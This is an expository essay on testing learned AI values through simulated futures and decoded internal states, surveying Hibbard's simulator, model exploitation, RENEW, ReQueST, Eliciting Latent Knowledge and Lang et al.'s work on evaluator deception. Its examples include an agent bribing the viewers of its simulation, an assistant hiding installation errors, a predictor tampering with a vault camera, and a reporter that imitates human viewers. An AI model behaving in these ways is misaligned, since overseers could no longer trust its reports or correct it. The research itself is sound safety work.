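Two systems that predict the restaurant customer's orders equally well can still act differently on her behalf. To see how, a tester can run a simulation in the world model for each inferred utility function, with an assistant that acts on that function. In one simulation the customer reads the dessert menu, and in the other she asks for a menu but never gets it. This shows the tester where the systems differ, but the tester still needs a reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

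Simulation also reduces the waiting that passive observation requires. In the bus example, the two sets of rewards lead to different choices only after the timetable changes. A tester can start the world model with the new timetable today and see whether the assistant keeps the man off the bus.

### Hibbard's simulator

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (Hibbard, 2012) describes a complete system for tests of this kind. Bill Hibbard had earlier worked on Vis5D, a program that let scientists explore simulated weather in three dimensions. He wanted to let AI designers explore the consequences of a utility function in a similar way before any machine acted on it.

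The system first needs a world model. A learner watches the world and compares programs that could have produced what it observed. It selects the program q with the largest value of

P(h | q) × 4^−(length of q in bits)

Here h is the history of actions and the observations that followed them, and P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced those observations. Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the observations were 1, 0 and 1, then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. The second factor is a prior that favours short programs, as Freeman's does, but it ignores running time. Each extra bit divides the weight by four, so a program that is ten bits longer has to make the observations about a million times more probable to be preferred.

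A learner can't find out what actions do unless somebody acts, and Hibbard did not want an untested machine to act. He therefore leaves the acting to many surrogate agents, which are separate from the learner and from each other. They are machines of about human ability that talk with people and communicate with them visually. The learner watches the people, the surrogates and physical objects for a period the designers choose, and then reports its model. Hibbard cites a proof that the learner will report the model accurately and do nothing else. The proof doesn't cover the surrogates, which the design assumes are safe.

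Next, the testers place a proposed agent inside the model. The agent calculates the value V of a history from two formulas:

V(h) = u(h) + γ × (the largest V(h, a) among all actions a)

V(h, a) = the sum, over all observations o, of P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

The utility function under test is u, and γ is the discount factor. The agent takes the action with the largest V(h, a). The simulator then draws an observation from P(o | h, a) and adds it to the history, and the agent chooses again, until a fixed end time.

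Because the observations are random, the testers run the simulation many times to get an ensemble of futures. Hibbard describes users who pan and zoom around a simulated future as they would in Google Earth, compare several futures side by side and compute statistics about people's health and wealth. These pictures might not show the model's state accurately, but that is a separate problem.

An ensemble of 1,000 futures will almost certainly include an event that has a 1 per cent chance of happening in each. But all 1,000 come from the one program that the learner selected. If a second program were nearly as probable and predicted that the agent's plan would cause a famine, the ensemble would not reflect that prediction. Averaging over every possible program would solve this problem, but no computer could finish the calculation. Hibbard cites a proof that a computer can find the single best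 program in finite time, though he left open how to do it with a realistic amount of computation.

### Why nobody may watch

Hibbard's rules forbid anyone to view a simulated future until the whole run has ended. A detailed world model might include the fact that people have built a simulator for testing agents. An agent that plans with this model could then predict that people will look at its simulation, and it might offer to work for them in the real world if they change the simulation in its favour.

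Three parts of the design reduce the agent's incentive to offer such a bribe: the utility function refers only to simulated events, it is zero for everything after the end time, and viewers see nothing until that time has passed. The agent therefore has nothing to gain by the time anyone reads the offer. Simulations running at the same time could still influence each other through the people who view them. Hibbard did not claim to have resolved these issues completely, and he thought the greatest risk was that users would be tempted to connect the system to the real world for their own benefit.

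### If the system inferred the utility function

Hibbard's simulator accepts a utility function from any source. In the 2012 paper, designers propose one and examine the simulated outcome. Suppose their function counts the apples in a woman's kitchen, and the simulated kitchen fills to the ceiling with apples. The designers can tell immediately that the function is wrong, because they remember what they meant it to do.

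In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argued that machines should learn human values statistically. With a learned function, the designers have no original intention to compare the kitchen with. Testers can still easily reject a kitchen full of apples, but if the simulated assistant moves the woman to a smaller town, they have to decide whether it has misread her or noticed something she hasn't.

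Inference also makes the test less independent. Imagine a system with a single world model, trained only to predict. The system infers what the woman wants from what the model predicts she would do in unrecorded situations. The model wrongly predicts that she would go to great lengths to avoid her neighbours, so the system infers that she dislikes company and plans a solitary life for her. When the testers run this plan in the same model, the simulated woman avoids her neighbours and never complains. The same mistake produced the inferred value, the plan and its apparent success. If designers had written the utility function by hand, their mistakes would at least not have come from the model.

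### Does the simulation have to be accurate?

Hibbard says the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, because it shows the future the agent expects to bring about, and that is enough to reveal what the utility function rewards. The example of a utility function that counts apples supports his view. The simulator may get the size of the kitchen and the price of apples wrong, but it still shows an agent piling up more apples than anyone could eat.

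This works because the agent's own model predicts the bad result. Suppose instead that the agent has a reasonable utility function, which gives weight to people's health, but its model wrongly predicts that a preservative is harmless, so it plans to spray the apples with it. In every simulated future, people eat the apples and stay well. Running more futures doesn't help, because the error that led the agent to choose the spray also keeps the illness out of the simulation.

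So a simulation can reveal a harm that the agent would cause knowingly, but not one that its model fails to predict. An unpredicted harm matters just as much to the people who eat the apples. It also makes the test of inferred values ambiguous, since a pleasant simulated future may mean either that the values are right or that the model omits the damage.

Hibbard's formulas use the probabilities P(o | h, a) both in the agent's planning and in the simulator's choice of what happens next. The simulated agent will therefore sometimes see unlikely events, but it never finds out that its model is wrong, because the model is right inside the simulation. In the real world, it would discover that the preservative makes people ill and would have to respond. It might stop spraying or hide the evidence, but testers would not see either response in the simulation.

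### The last part of the run

The fixed end time changes the agent's behaviour as the end approaches. Suppose each simulated step is a day and the assistant looks after the woman's orchard. Repairing the pump loses the assistant 20 points and then earns it 1 point that day and every day afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of these points is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so the repair is worthwhile. If only 22 days remain, the series is worth 19.8 points, less than the 20 lost, so the assistant leaves the pump broken. A tester who looked only at those last three weeks might conclude that it doesn't care about the orchard.

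The end time can also hide bad behaviour. An agent might do something harmful this year for a benefit that arrives in ten years. If the run ends after five years, the benefit isn't counted, so the simulated agent behaves well while an agent without the cutoff would not.

Hibbard's remedy is to run the simulation past the period that the testers care about. The extra time needed depends on the discount factor, γ. If the rewards are the same at every step, those more than n steps ahead carry a share γ^n of the total weight. When γ is 0.99, rewards more than 300 steps ahead carry about 5 per cent of the weight. If each step is a day, testers who want to study the first 100 days might therefore simulate 400 and ignore the last 300. When γ is 0.999, they would need almost 3,000 extra days to bring the share down to 5 per cent. A very large reward beyond the end of the simulation could matter more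 than these percentages suggest.

### Small errors over many steps

Longer runs reduce the distortion at the end but give the model more chances to make errors. If each simulated day has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, about 37 per cent of runs (0.99^100) are free of errors after 100 days, and fewer than 2 per cent after 400. Even if the testers ignore the last 300 days, the agent's plan for the first 100 still depends on the model's predictions for those 300.

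An error needn't ruin a simulation. The tester can usually ignore a mistake about the colour of a neighbour's car, but if the model wrongly predicts that the neighbour would accept an insult calmly, everything it predicts afterwards between the two households may be wrong. Errors are also often correlated, because a model that has made one may be simulating a situation unlike any in its data.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how simulations drift from reality in a setting where the real outcome was known. It tested seven world models that generate video of robots or human hands at work. Each model received the opening camera images and a record of the movements that the robot or hand went on to make, and had to show what those movements caused. The researchers compared the results with film of the real events, using 335 recordings of four tasks: picking fruit, hanging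 towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The recordings with human operators lasted about two minutes each, and roughly 40 per cent of the attempts in them failed.

The failures matter because a model can produce a convincing video of the wrong outcome. In one example, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, while the gripper in the generated video picks it up. A tester who saw only the generated video would have no reason to doubt it.

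The table gives results for one of the robots, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score averages three measures: whether the physical outcomes were right, whether the objects and the robot's arms were in the right places, and whether they looked right.

| World model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full recording | Physical outcomes, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
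| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 38.3 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 33.4 |

Every model's overall score fell as the recordings went on, and the ranking changed. Cosmos 3 was second after 30 seconds but last over the full recordings. GE-Sim 2.0, the best of the five, scored 97 for the position of the robot's arms across three camera views but only 60 for physical outcomes, because it often showed the arms moving correctly but got the result of the movement wrong. Duan and colleagues caution that the models differ in training and design, so the scores don't show which design choice caused the differences.

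These models predict fruit and towels for two minutes, whereas Hibbard's simulator would have to predict people for years, including what they believe and how they respond to a new kind of machine. The comparison shows that a believable simulation is weak evidence of a correct one. It doesn't prove that Hibbard's simulator would fail, since a simulator can predict whether a shop will close without modeling the folds in a towel.

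### Plans that depend on errors

The figure of 99 per cent applies to ordinary steps. An agent that plans doesn't choose ordinary steps, because it compares many possible plans and takes the one its model rates highest. A plan can get a high rating because it is good or because the model overestimates it.

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, each really worth 50 points, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 82 on average. The agent picks that plan, which earns about 82 points in the simulation but 50 in reality. A plan picked at random would have an average error of zero. The overestimate of about 32 points comes from choosing the plan with the highest estimate, and considering more plans would make it larger.

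Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives it an exact definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average. A learned model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) in the real environment, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model

A tester who chose between these policies by simulation would choose the worse one.

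The main theorem assumes that the available policies include every small variation on some policy, and that the choice of policy makes some difference both in the model and in reality. Under these assumptions, if the model's ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking, the model reverses the order of at least one pair. This rules out a model whose only fault is to rate some unequal policies as equal. In the proof, if some small change to a policy improves it in reality but makes it worse in the model, the policies before and after the change are the reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings are the same. The result still holds when the agent considers only policies that are close to the best, so ignoring obviously bad plans doesn't avoid the problem.

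In spite of its title, the paper doesn't show that every imperfect model is exploitable. A model can be wrong about many things and still rank all the policies correctly. A reversal can also be too small to matter, so the paper derives a limit on its size. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's probabilities for what happens next are never wrong by more than δ. Then the model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε points each way, provided that

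1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent's plans matter. It is 10 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99.

For a model with an error δ of 0.01, the formula limits the disagreement to about 0.8 points at a horizon of 10 steps, where no policy can earn more than 10 points. At 100 steps, where the maximum is 100, the limit is about 50 points. One policy could then be 50 points better than another in reality but 50 points worse in the model. Keeping this limit below 1 point at 100 steps would require a model error of about 1 in 10,000. The limit describes the worst case, and most models would probably do much better. The theory also assumes a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully, which isn't true of people's beliefs.

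The paper shows that whenever a faulty world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some faulty reward function would reverse the same ranking in the real environment. So if a simulated assistant prefers the worse policy, testers can't tell from that preference alone whether the fault is in the world model or the utility function.

### Asking people to repair the model

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, who also co-wrote the theory, tried to correct such errors in *RENEW* (2026). In their example, an agent has to cross a maze. The correct route takes seven steps, but in the agent's model it can pass through a wall and arrive in three. If testers ask people which route is better, people may choose the short one and so reinforce the error. Asking which route is more realistic should lead them to choose the long one, because they know that walls are solid.

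RENEW turns the answers into training data. If L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a simulated sequence, then the predicted chance that a person calls sequence A more realistic than sequence B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(L(A) − L(B))))

Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the answers. To avoid wasting questions, RENEW trains several copies of the model and asks mostly about situations where the copies disagree.

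With 1,600 answers, this method raised the share of correctly predicted steps in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. The same number of questions about randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2 per cent. In 20-by-20 mazes, the improvement was smaller, from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent. However, teaching a model from scratch with comparisons took around a million of them to match or improve on what a model learned from 1,000 observed steps.

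In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules of each maze answered the questions instead of people, so the researchers had the answer key that testers of human values lack. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect people to notice gross errors such as a passage through a wall, but they don't claim that people could correct subtle physics. Errors about people may be harder still, because nobody can tell from a short clip whether a neighbour would really have forgiven the insult. The method of choosing questions can also miss errors that all the copies share. If they all learned from data in which the preservative never made anyone ill, they may all agree that it is safe, and RENEW would rarely ask about it.

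The remaining errors also show why the 99 per cent calculation can mislead. Errors in a maze occur at particular places, so a route that avoids those places is correct however long it is, while an agent looking for a shortcut goes straight to the hole that the model wrongly places in a wall. Testers therefore learn more by checking the steps that a plan relies on than by measuring average accuracy.

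### Learning values from events that never happened

Researchers have also used simulated futures to find out what people want. ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues developed and Rahtz and colleagues tried in 3D environments in 2022, asks people to label hypothetical behaviour, so they can label a crash without a real one happening. According to *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), the system first learns a world model from recordings that contain no rewards. It then repeatedly searches for simulated sequences whose labels would be especially informative, asks a person to label them and updates its reward model.

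Running the inferred world model forward addresses a weakness of passive observation, because a simulator could show de Font-Reaulx a scorpion that no recording contains and ask him about it. The system would still have to interpret his answer.

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared their own version of ReQueST with a new method on a car-racing game. ReQueST's search took over three minutes to produce each 50-step sequence, so the person spent about four hours waiting for the 75 sequences used for the best model. In the new method, the person drives inside the world model for about five minutes, both driving properly and making deliberate mistakes. The system cuts the drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether the driving in each clip is safe and, if both clips are safe, which is better. These safety answers, the "justifications", count for more in training than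 ordinary preferences do.

The researchers then tested the resulting drivers in the actual game. Drivers trained with justifications left the road significantly less often than drivers trained on preferences alone, but they scored fewer points. The drivers had learned entirely inside the world model, whereas a conventional learning program with access to the game's own scoring spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

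The experiment also shows how faults in the world model affect what the system learns about values. Two people judged the same 600 pairs of clips, and both skipped 172 of them, partly because the model had generated impossible scenes. With only 25 recorded drives instead of 600, the model could barely reproduce a turn, but the cars still drove fairly well. With 10 recorded drives, the cars could hardly drive at all.

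The cars still performed adequately when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but performance fell sharply when they changed both. The researchers think the inferred reward was probably for staying on grey and avoiding green. The person had meant that cars should stay on the road, but the road was grey in every simulated clip, so the person's answers could not distinguish the two rules. Simulation adds situations to the data only if the world model can generate them.

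In this game, the experimenters could find the mistake because they had a score. Robotics offers a similar check. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that infers a reward from demonstrations without any record of the demonstrator's actions. It learns a world model at the same time and uses the inferred reward to choose among simulated futures. In under 40 minutes, it learned to pick up an object and put it in place. The best saved version succeeded 82 per cent of the time, and the last saved version 68 per cent. The researchers knew which version was best because they had counted real successes, a count that someone with only the inferred reward and the simulations would not have had.

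### Futures with no record

Testers can check part of a simulator against history by starting it from the recorded state of a town five years ago, feeding in the actions that people and machines took, and comparing the simulated years with the real ones. Weather forecasters get this kind of evidence every day. If the simulator did badly, it would need repair before anyone relied on its predictions. A close match would justify more trust in its predictions about ordinary events.

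But the testers most need to know what happens when a new agent, perhaps far more capable than any person, pursues the inferred values for years. No history contains such an agent. The surrogates in Hibbard's design can't stand in for it, because they are only as capable as people, and the proposed agent might do things that none of them tried. Its plans would then lead to the parts of the model supported by the least data, where a search for high ratings is most likely to find errors.

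People's behaviour may also change once the agent starts acting. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions a precedent in economics, the Lucas critique, which is that a policy based on a model of past behaviour can fail because people adapt to the policy. If an assistant starts keeping dessert menus away from people who seem to regret dessert, some of them may stop expressing regret. A model trained on their earlier, honest remarks would not predict this.

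Direct comparison would require running the plan. Duan and colleagues could do that because a missed fruit does no harm. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that designers collect some records of failure safely, such as by letting a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. That works if plastic cups fall like porcelain ones. For a plan that could cause a famine or remove people's control over their own lives, nobody knows what a safe substitute would be, and a full trial could cause the harm the test was supposed to prevent.

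## What can be learned by rendering the states the system has inferred?

Testers can check what the system infers about a single moment by comparing it with a recorded scene, whereas a simulated future has nothing real to be compared with. The system watches the recording and infers the state of the scene. A decoder, a program that turns the system's internal numbers into a form people can understand, then renders that state as a picture, a map or a few lines of text. A person compares this rendering with the scene. Hibbard's pictures of simulated futures would also need a decoder.

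Suppose a boy in a kitchen has just put the last apple in his pocket. The comparison can go wrong at three points. The system may infer that he put the apple back in the bowl. If it correctly infers that the apple is in his pocket, the decoder may still draw the apple in the bowl, because most of its training pictures showed apples in bowls. And if the decoder draws the boy with a bulging pocket, the tester may think he is carrying a ball.

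### A camera the system never sees

Testers can check some of this with two cameras, one over the kitchen door and one over the window. A counter hides the floor behind it from the door camera, and the system gets only that camera's film. The boy walks behind the counter with a bowl of apples and comes out with the bowl empty. The decoder draws a map of the whole room, including the hidden floor, and the testers check the map against the window camera's film, which shows where the apples went.

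Suppose a decoder draws a map from the state the system inferred for each of 200 recordings, and in 140 of them a boy leaves apples on a low shelf. A decoder that always drew the apples on the shelf would be right 70 per cent of the time, whatever the system had inferred. The other 60 recordings are more informative. If the maps are right in 50 of those and in most of the 140, the state must be giving the decoder evidence about the apples, such as how long the boy was out of sight.

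That still doesn't prove that the system had worked out where the apples were. A state can contain something close to a copy of the film, and a decoder trained on enough kitchens could work out the locations from that copy itself. The decoder's maps would be correct, but the system might act on a different conclusion.

When a map is wrong, the system's predictions can help locate the fault. If the map shows the apples in the cupboard but the system predicts that the boy will go back to the shelf for them, the state is probably right and the decoder wrong. The testers can also give the decoder a state from an unrelated recording. If it still draws apples on the shelf, it is probably drawing what kitchens usually contain. The testers can check whether people misread the maps by showing them maps of rooms that the testers furnished themselves and counting the mistakes.

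### What no camera records

Suppose the decoder adds a caption to the map: "The boy thinks his mother hasn't counted the apples, and he wants to give them to his friends." The window camera can't confirm either claim. More cameras would only show his face and hands from other angles, and a brain scanner would produce another recording that somebody has to interpret.

Testers can come close to checking simple beliefs by controlling what a person sees. If they move the apples to the cupboard while the boy is at school, he almost certainly still believes they are on the shelf, so a caption that says he expects them in the cupboard is wrong. This relies on an assumption about how people form beliefs, but nearly everybody shares it. Desires are harder to arrange. The testers could promise the boy a toy if the apples reach his friends, but they would then have to infer whether he wants the toy.

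For desires, then, the testers can only check whether a caption is plausible. They would reject a caption saying the boy wants the apples to rot, but they might accept one saying he wants to please his friends, and equally one saying he wants to annoy his sister. If designers trained the decoder on people's approval of its captions, it would learn to write captions that people believe.

### Two reporters with the same score

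*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this danger in a setting where the facts are much clearer than anyone's desires. An AI system operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and a camera films the vault. The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they like.

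Some of these actions are too complicated for a person to follow. They might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted film would look fine. But to predict that film correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so its state contains information that people would want and that the film doesn't show.

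The natural remedy is a *reporter*, a decoder that answers questions about the predictor's state, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Designers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in that training. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the state represents the diamond and describes it in words. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether the point with the diamond lies inside the vault. A *human simulator* extracts only the film and the actions from the state, predicts what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

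If the designers have 1,000 labelled questions and every label is right, both reporters score 1,000. If people got ten of the labels wrong in a predictable way, the human simulator could copy the mistakes and still score 1,000, while the translator would score 990. The reporters give different answers only in scenes where people would draw the wrong conclusion, and the designers have no reliable labels for those scenes.

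A decoder that writes captions about desires could be a translator, which reports the desire that the system attributes to the boy, or a simulator, which reports the desire that a viewer would attribute to him. When the system has reached a surprising conclusion, whether right or wrong, the simulator's caption would be more convincing. The tester would then approve a description of the boy that the system doesn't use.

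A withheld camera helps somewhat, because it supplies correct labels for scenes that a viewer of the door camera would misjudge. But a reporter could pass the test by imitating a viewer who had seen both films. In one of the stronger versions that Christiano and colleagues consider, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers and then supplies the labels herself. She might exploit one of a hundred possible faults in the camera's software while a viewer thinks of only three others. A reporter that imitates somebody who patiently checks all hundred would also match her labels. It would fail only on a fault that no person knows about, and a very capable system might be the first to find one.

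None of this shows that training would produce a human simulator. The report's method is to look for any plausible case in which a proposal fails, and to reject the proposal if one exists. Direct translation might well be simpler, since a human simulator has to contain a model of a person's reasoning. The counterargument is that a translator gets more complicated as the predictor's model becomes less like the human one. If the predictor describes the room atom by atom, counting the people in it may take more computation than imitating a human viewer.

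The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, later received 197 proposals from other people and awarded $274,000 in prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. It also described counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which made up about 90 per cent of the entries.

One of the prize-winning ideas compares the reporter's answers with each other. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts to put up a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond, each faster than the last. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The theft hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a translator's answers hardly change either, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe. A tester can notice this switch without knowing where the diamond is,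 much as one can check that a cosine program gives the same result for an angle and its negative without knowing the correct value.

The Alignment Research Center objected that the predictor's state might not change smoothly with the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what that state describes. Desires add a further difficulty, because testers would have to know which changes to a scene should not affect what a person wants.

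### Things that exist only in a person's model

The question of whether a diamond is in a room has an answer, but Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that a question about what somebody values may not have one outside her own view of the world. A woman who wants her neighbours to be happy wouldn't be satisfied if they smiled while miserable. But she infers happiness, and even trees and cars, from what she sees and hears, and her values concern these inferred things. To render her values, a decoder has to find what corresponds to each of these things in the system's model.

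Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to what a person values. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied by merely believing that they are. If the system's model contains no ghosts, the decoder can leave the desire out or substitute something related, such as well-kept graves. She might approve of a picture of tidy graves, but it still wouldn't be a correct rendering of her desire, because no state of the world would satisfy that desire as she understands it. More ordinary desires may have the same problem. Someone may want to eat only "natural" food when nothing in the chemistry or history of food matches her idea of it.

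If the system adopts her model of the world, it takes on her errors and predicts badly, but if it keeps its own, some of her values may have no meaning in that model. Wentworth thinks some concepts avoid this problem. Trees, for example, form a pattern that repeats across the planet, and studying one reveals something about the others, so even a machine with a very different model would have reason to represent them.

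*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a post on the same forum, makes a more optimistic case. It argues that efficient concepts are largely a feature of the world, so capable systems should arrive at ones that people recognise. It also argues that many parts of a system have to use its world model, which should push the model towards a consistent format. Anyone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time. This would help most with concepts such as trees and diamonds. The post expresses more doubt about human values, because people may be too incoherent for their "values" to refer to anything definite.

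### Viewers who see only part of the scene

Even a perfect decoder must omit most of the state, because nobody could take all of it in. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. In others, pictures of news broadcasts show mass graves, and people rank those worlds low. The system may infer that people want killings kept out of the news.

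Something like this happened on a small scale in a 2017 experiment mentioned in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Human evaluators thought a simulated robot hand was grasping an object when it only appeared to be. From a single angle, a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap.

To analyse the problem, Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software while a person judges its work from a log file. What a log seems to be worth to her is an average:

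apparent value of a log = the sum, over everything that might have happened, of (how likely she thinks it is, given the log) × (what it is worth to her)

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to her if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, because she then has to hunt for the fault. No attempt is worth 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If she thinks a hidden failure has a 10 per cent chance, the expected value of the empty log is −0.6. She therefore rates it well above the log with the error, although hiding the error leaves her worse off. She would rate the log with the error higher only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six.

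A system that takes her ratings at face value will infer that she likes hidden errors. Even if the system knew exactly what she believes on seeing each log, her ratings would still reveal only averages. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so her ratings can't separate the value of one case from the value of the other, just as the man's bus trips couldn't separate early buses from late ones.

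Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much a person's ratings leave unknown about her values. Apart from an added constant, the only changes to her values that the ratings can't rule out are those that some reward function could produce and that average to zero, under her beliefs, for each thing she might observe. In some settings no such change exists, so her ratings determine her values up to that constant. Small errors in the system's model of her beliefs then cause only small errors in the values it infers.

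Lang and colleagues tried the idea in four versions of two small installation tasks, with a program in place of the human evaluator. When the system ignored the evaluator's limited view, it chose the wrong behaviour in all four. When it had a correct account of the evaluator's beliefs, it chose the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the ratings hadn't determined the answer. Real testers would have to find out what each viewer takes a rendering to mean. Lang and colleagues add that people don't form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment, so a practical method would probably have to model only their expectations about the features that matter to them.

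### A state rendered as words

Language models provide the best recent evidence about rendering states as text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a decoder for Claude, a family of models from the company Anthropic. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word. The decoder estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the words that the model produces then or later:

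J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activation at one layer, and h_final is a last-layer activation at the same point in the text or a later one. W converts a last-layer activation into a score for every word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average runs over positions in 1,000 texts. The formula picks out words that the activation makes the model generally ready to output, even if it isn't about to output them.

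The highest-scoring words can be informative. For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they included "spider", which appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. In another test, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and reported that the pain was gone. Before the model had read the user's question, the highest-scoring words included "unsafe" and "dangerous". When the dose was 1,000 mg, they included "safe".

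But the decoded part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the model can use information that doesn't appear in the words. To put line breaks in the right places when it continued a passage, the model needed to keep track of the length of each line, yet no numbers appeared on the list. They did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. So if testers don't find a desire in such a list, they can't conclude that the system hasn't inferred one.

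The decoder also produces separate words without grammar. If "wants" and "dessert" appeared while a model read about the restaurant customer, the tester couldn't tell whether the model represented her as wanting dessert or represented an onlooker as thinking she wanted it. That is the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator, and a decoder built to find what a model is ready to say seems poorly suited to detecting it.

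*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, an earlier project at the research group EleutherAI, examined the gap between a model's output and the contents of its state more directly. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple decoders applied to the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer anyway. This is encouraging because the correct answer was still easy to read from the state, but here too the researchers had known answers to check against.

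### Changing the state

Testers can also edit a state and see whether the system's predictions change to match. In the kitchen example, they would alter the state until the map showed the apples in the boy's school bag instead of on the shelf, and then run the world model forward. If the simulated boy goes to his bag when he is hungry, the numbers that the decoder reads as the position of the apples also affect the system's predictions. If he still goes to the shelf, the decoder may be reading something that the system doesn't use to predict what he does.

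Gurnee and colleagues made many edits of this kind. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, the answer changed as expected in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested whether the same edit worked across different questions, such as whether replacing France with China changed the answers for capital, language and continent. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Most failures involved concepts that had barely registered in the decoder before the edit.

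These results show that the decoded words often affect the model's answers, but also that a failed edit is hard to interpret, because the decoder may have found only part of what the model uses. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes a related problem with an older editing method. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when it wrote about Rome.

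In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Editing a value-learning system might likewise change its description of what a woman wants without changing how it treats her. Testers who edit an inferred desire should therefore check what the system plans to do for her as well as what it reports.

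An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. In a version that the Alignment Research Center considered, testers make the smallest change to the state that reverses one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later steps of the prediction, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers are plausible. A human simulator could pass if it responded to a change in one small part of the state as if it were a coded instruction, such as "answer as though the diamond were gone", and then gave the answers a person would expect in that case. The search for the smallest change would tend to find this code, because altering it is a smaller change than altering everything the predictor represents about the diamond. This is a theoretical worst case, and nobody reports having seen it in a trained system.

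If the edits are genuine, testers can use them to learn something about the rationality model that they can't learn from predictions alone. The three systems described earlier each gave the restaurant customer an 80 per cent chance of ordering dessert. One of them assumes she tends to choose what she likes less, so an edit that makes her want dessert more makes her less likely to order it. Testers would notice this and could reject the system as implausible.

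The other two systems both infer that she wants dessert, but one infers that she wants it twice as much and chooses half as reliably. If the testers set her desire to zero, both predictions fall to 50 per cent, as they should. If they instead add one point to her desire, the predictions rise to about 92 and 97 per cent. This edit shows that the systems describe her differently, but not which description is right, because her behaviour doesn't determine the scale of her desires.

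## If people approve of a simulated future, are the inferred values right?

In the easiest case for the testers, the simulation correctly predicts what the assistant would cause, and the rendering shows it faithfully. The assistant has inferred what the restaurant customer wants, and in the simulated future it moves her to a smaller town. The testers watch her life there and say whether they approve. Their answer depends partly on the inferred values, but also on their own tastes, which parts of her life they look at, and how this future came to be the one they were shown.

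### The last judge

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would work this out from models of people's minds. This calculation could run exactly as written and still produce a terrible outcome. In one case that worried Yudkowsky, 80 per cent of humanity still doesn't care about fairness after these improvements, and votes to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them.

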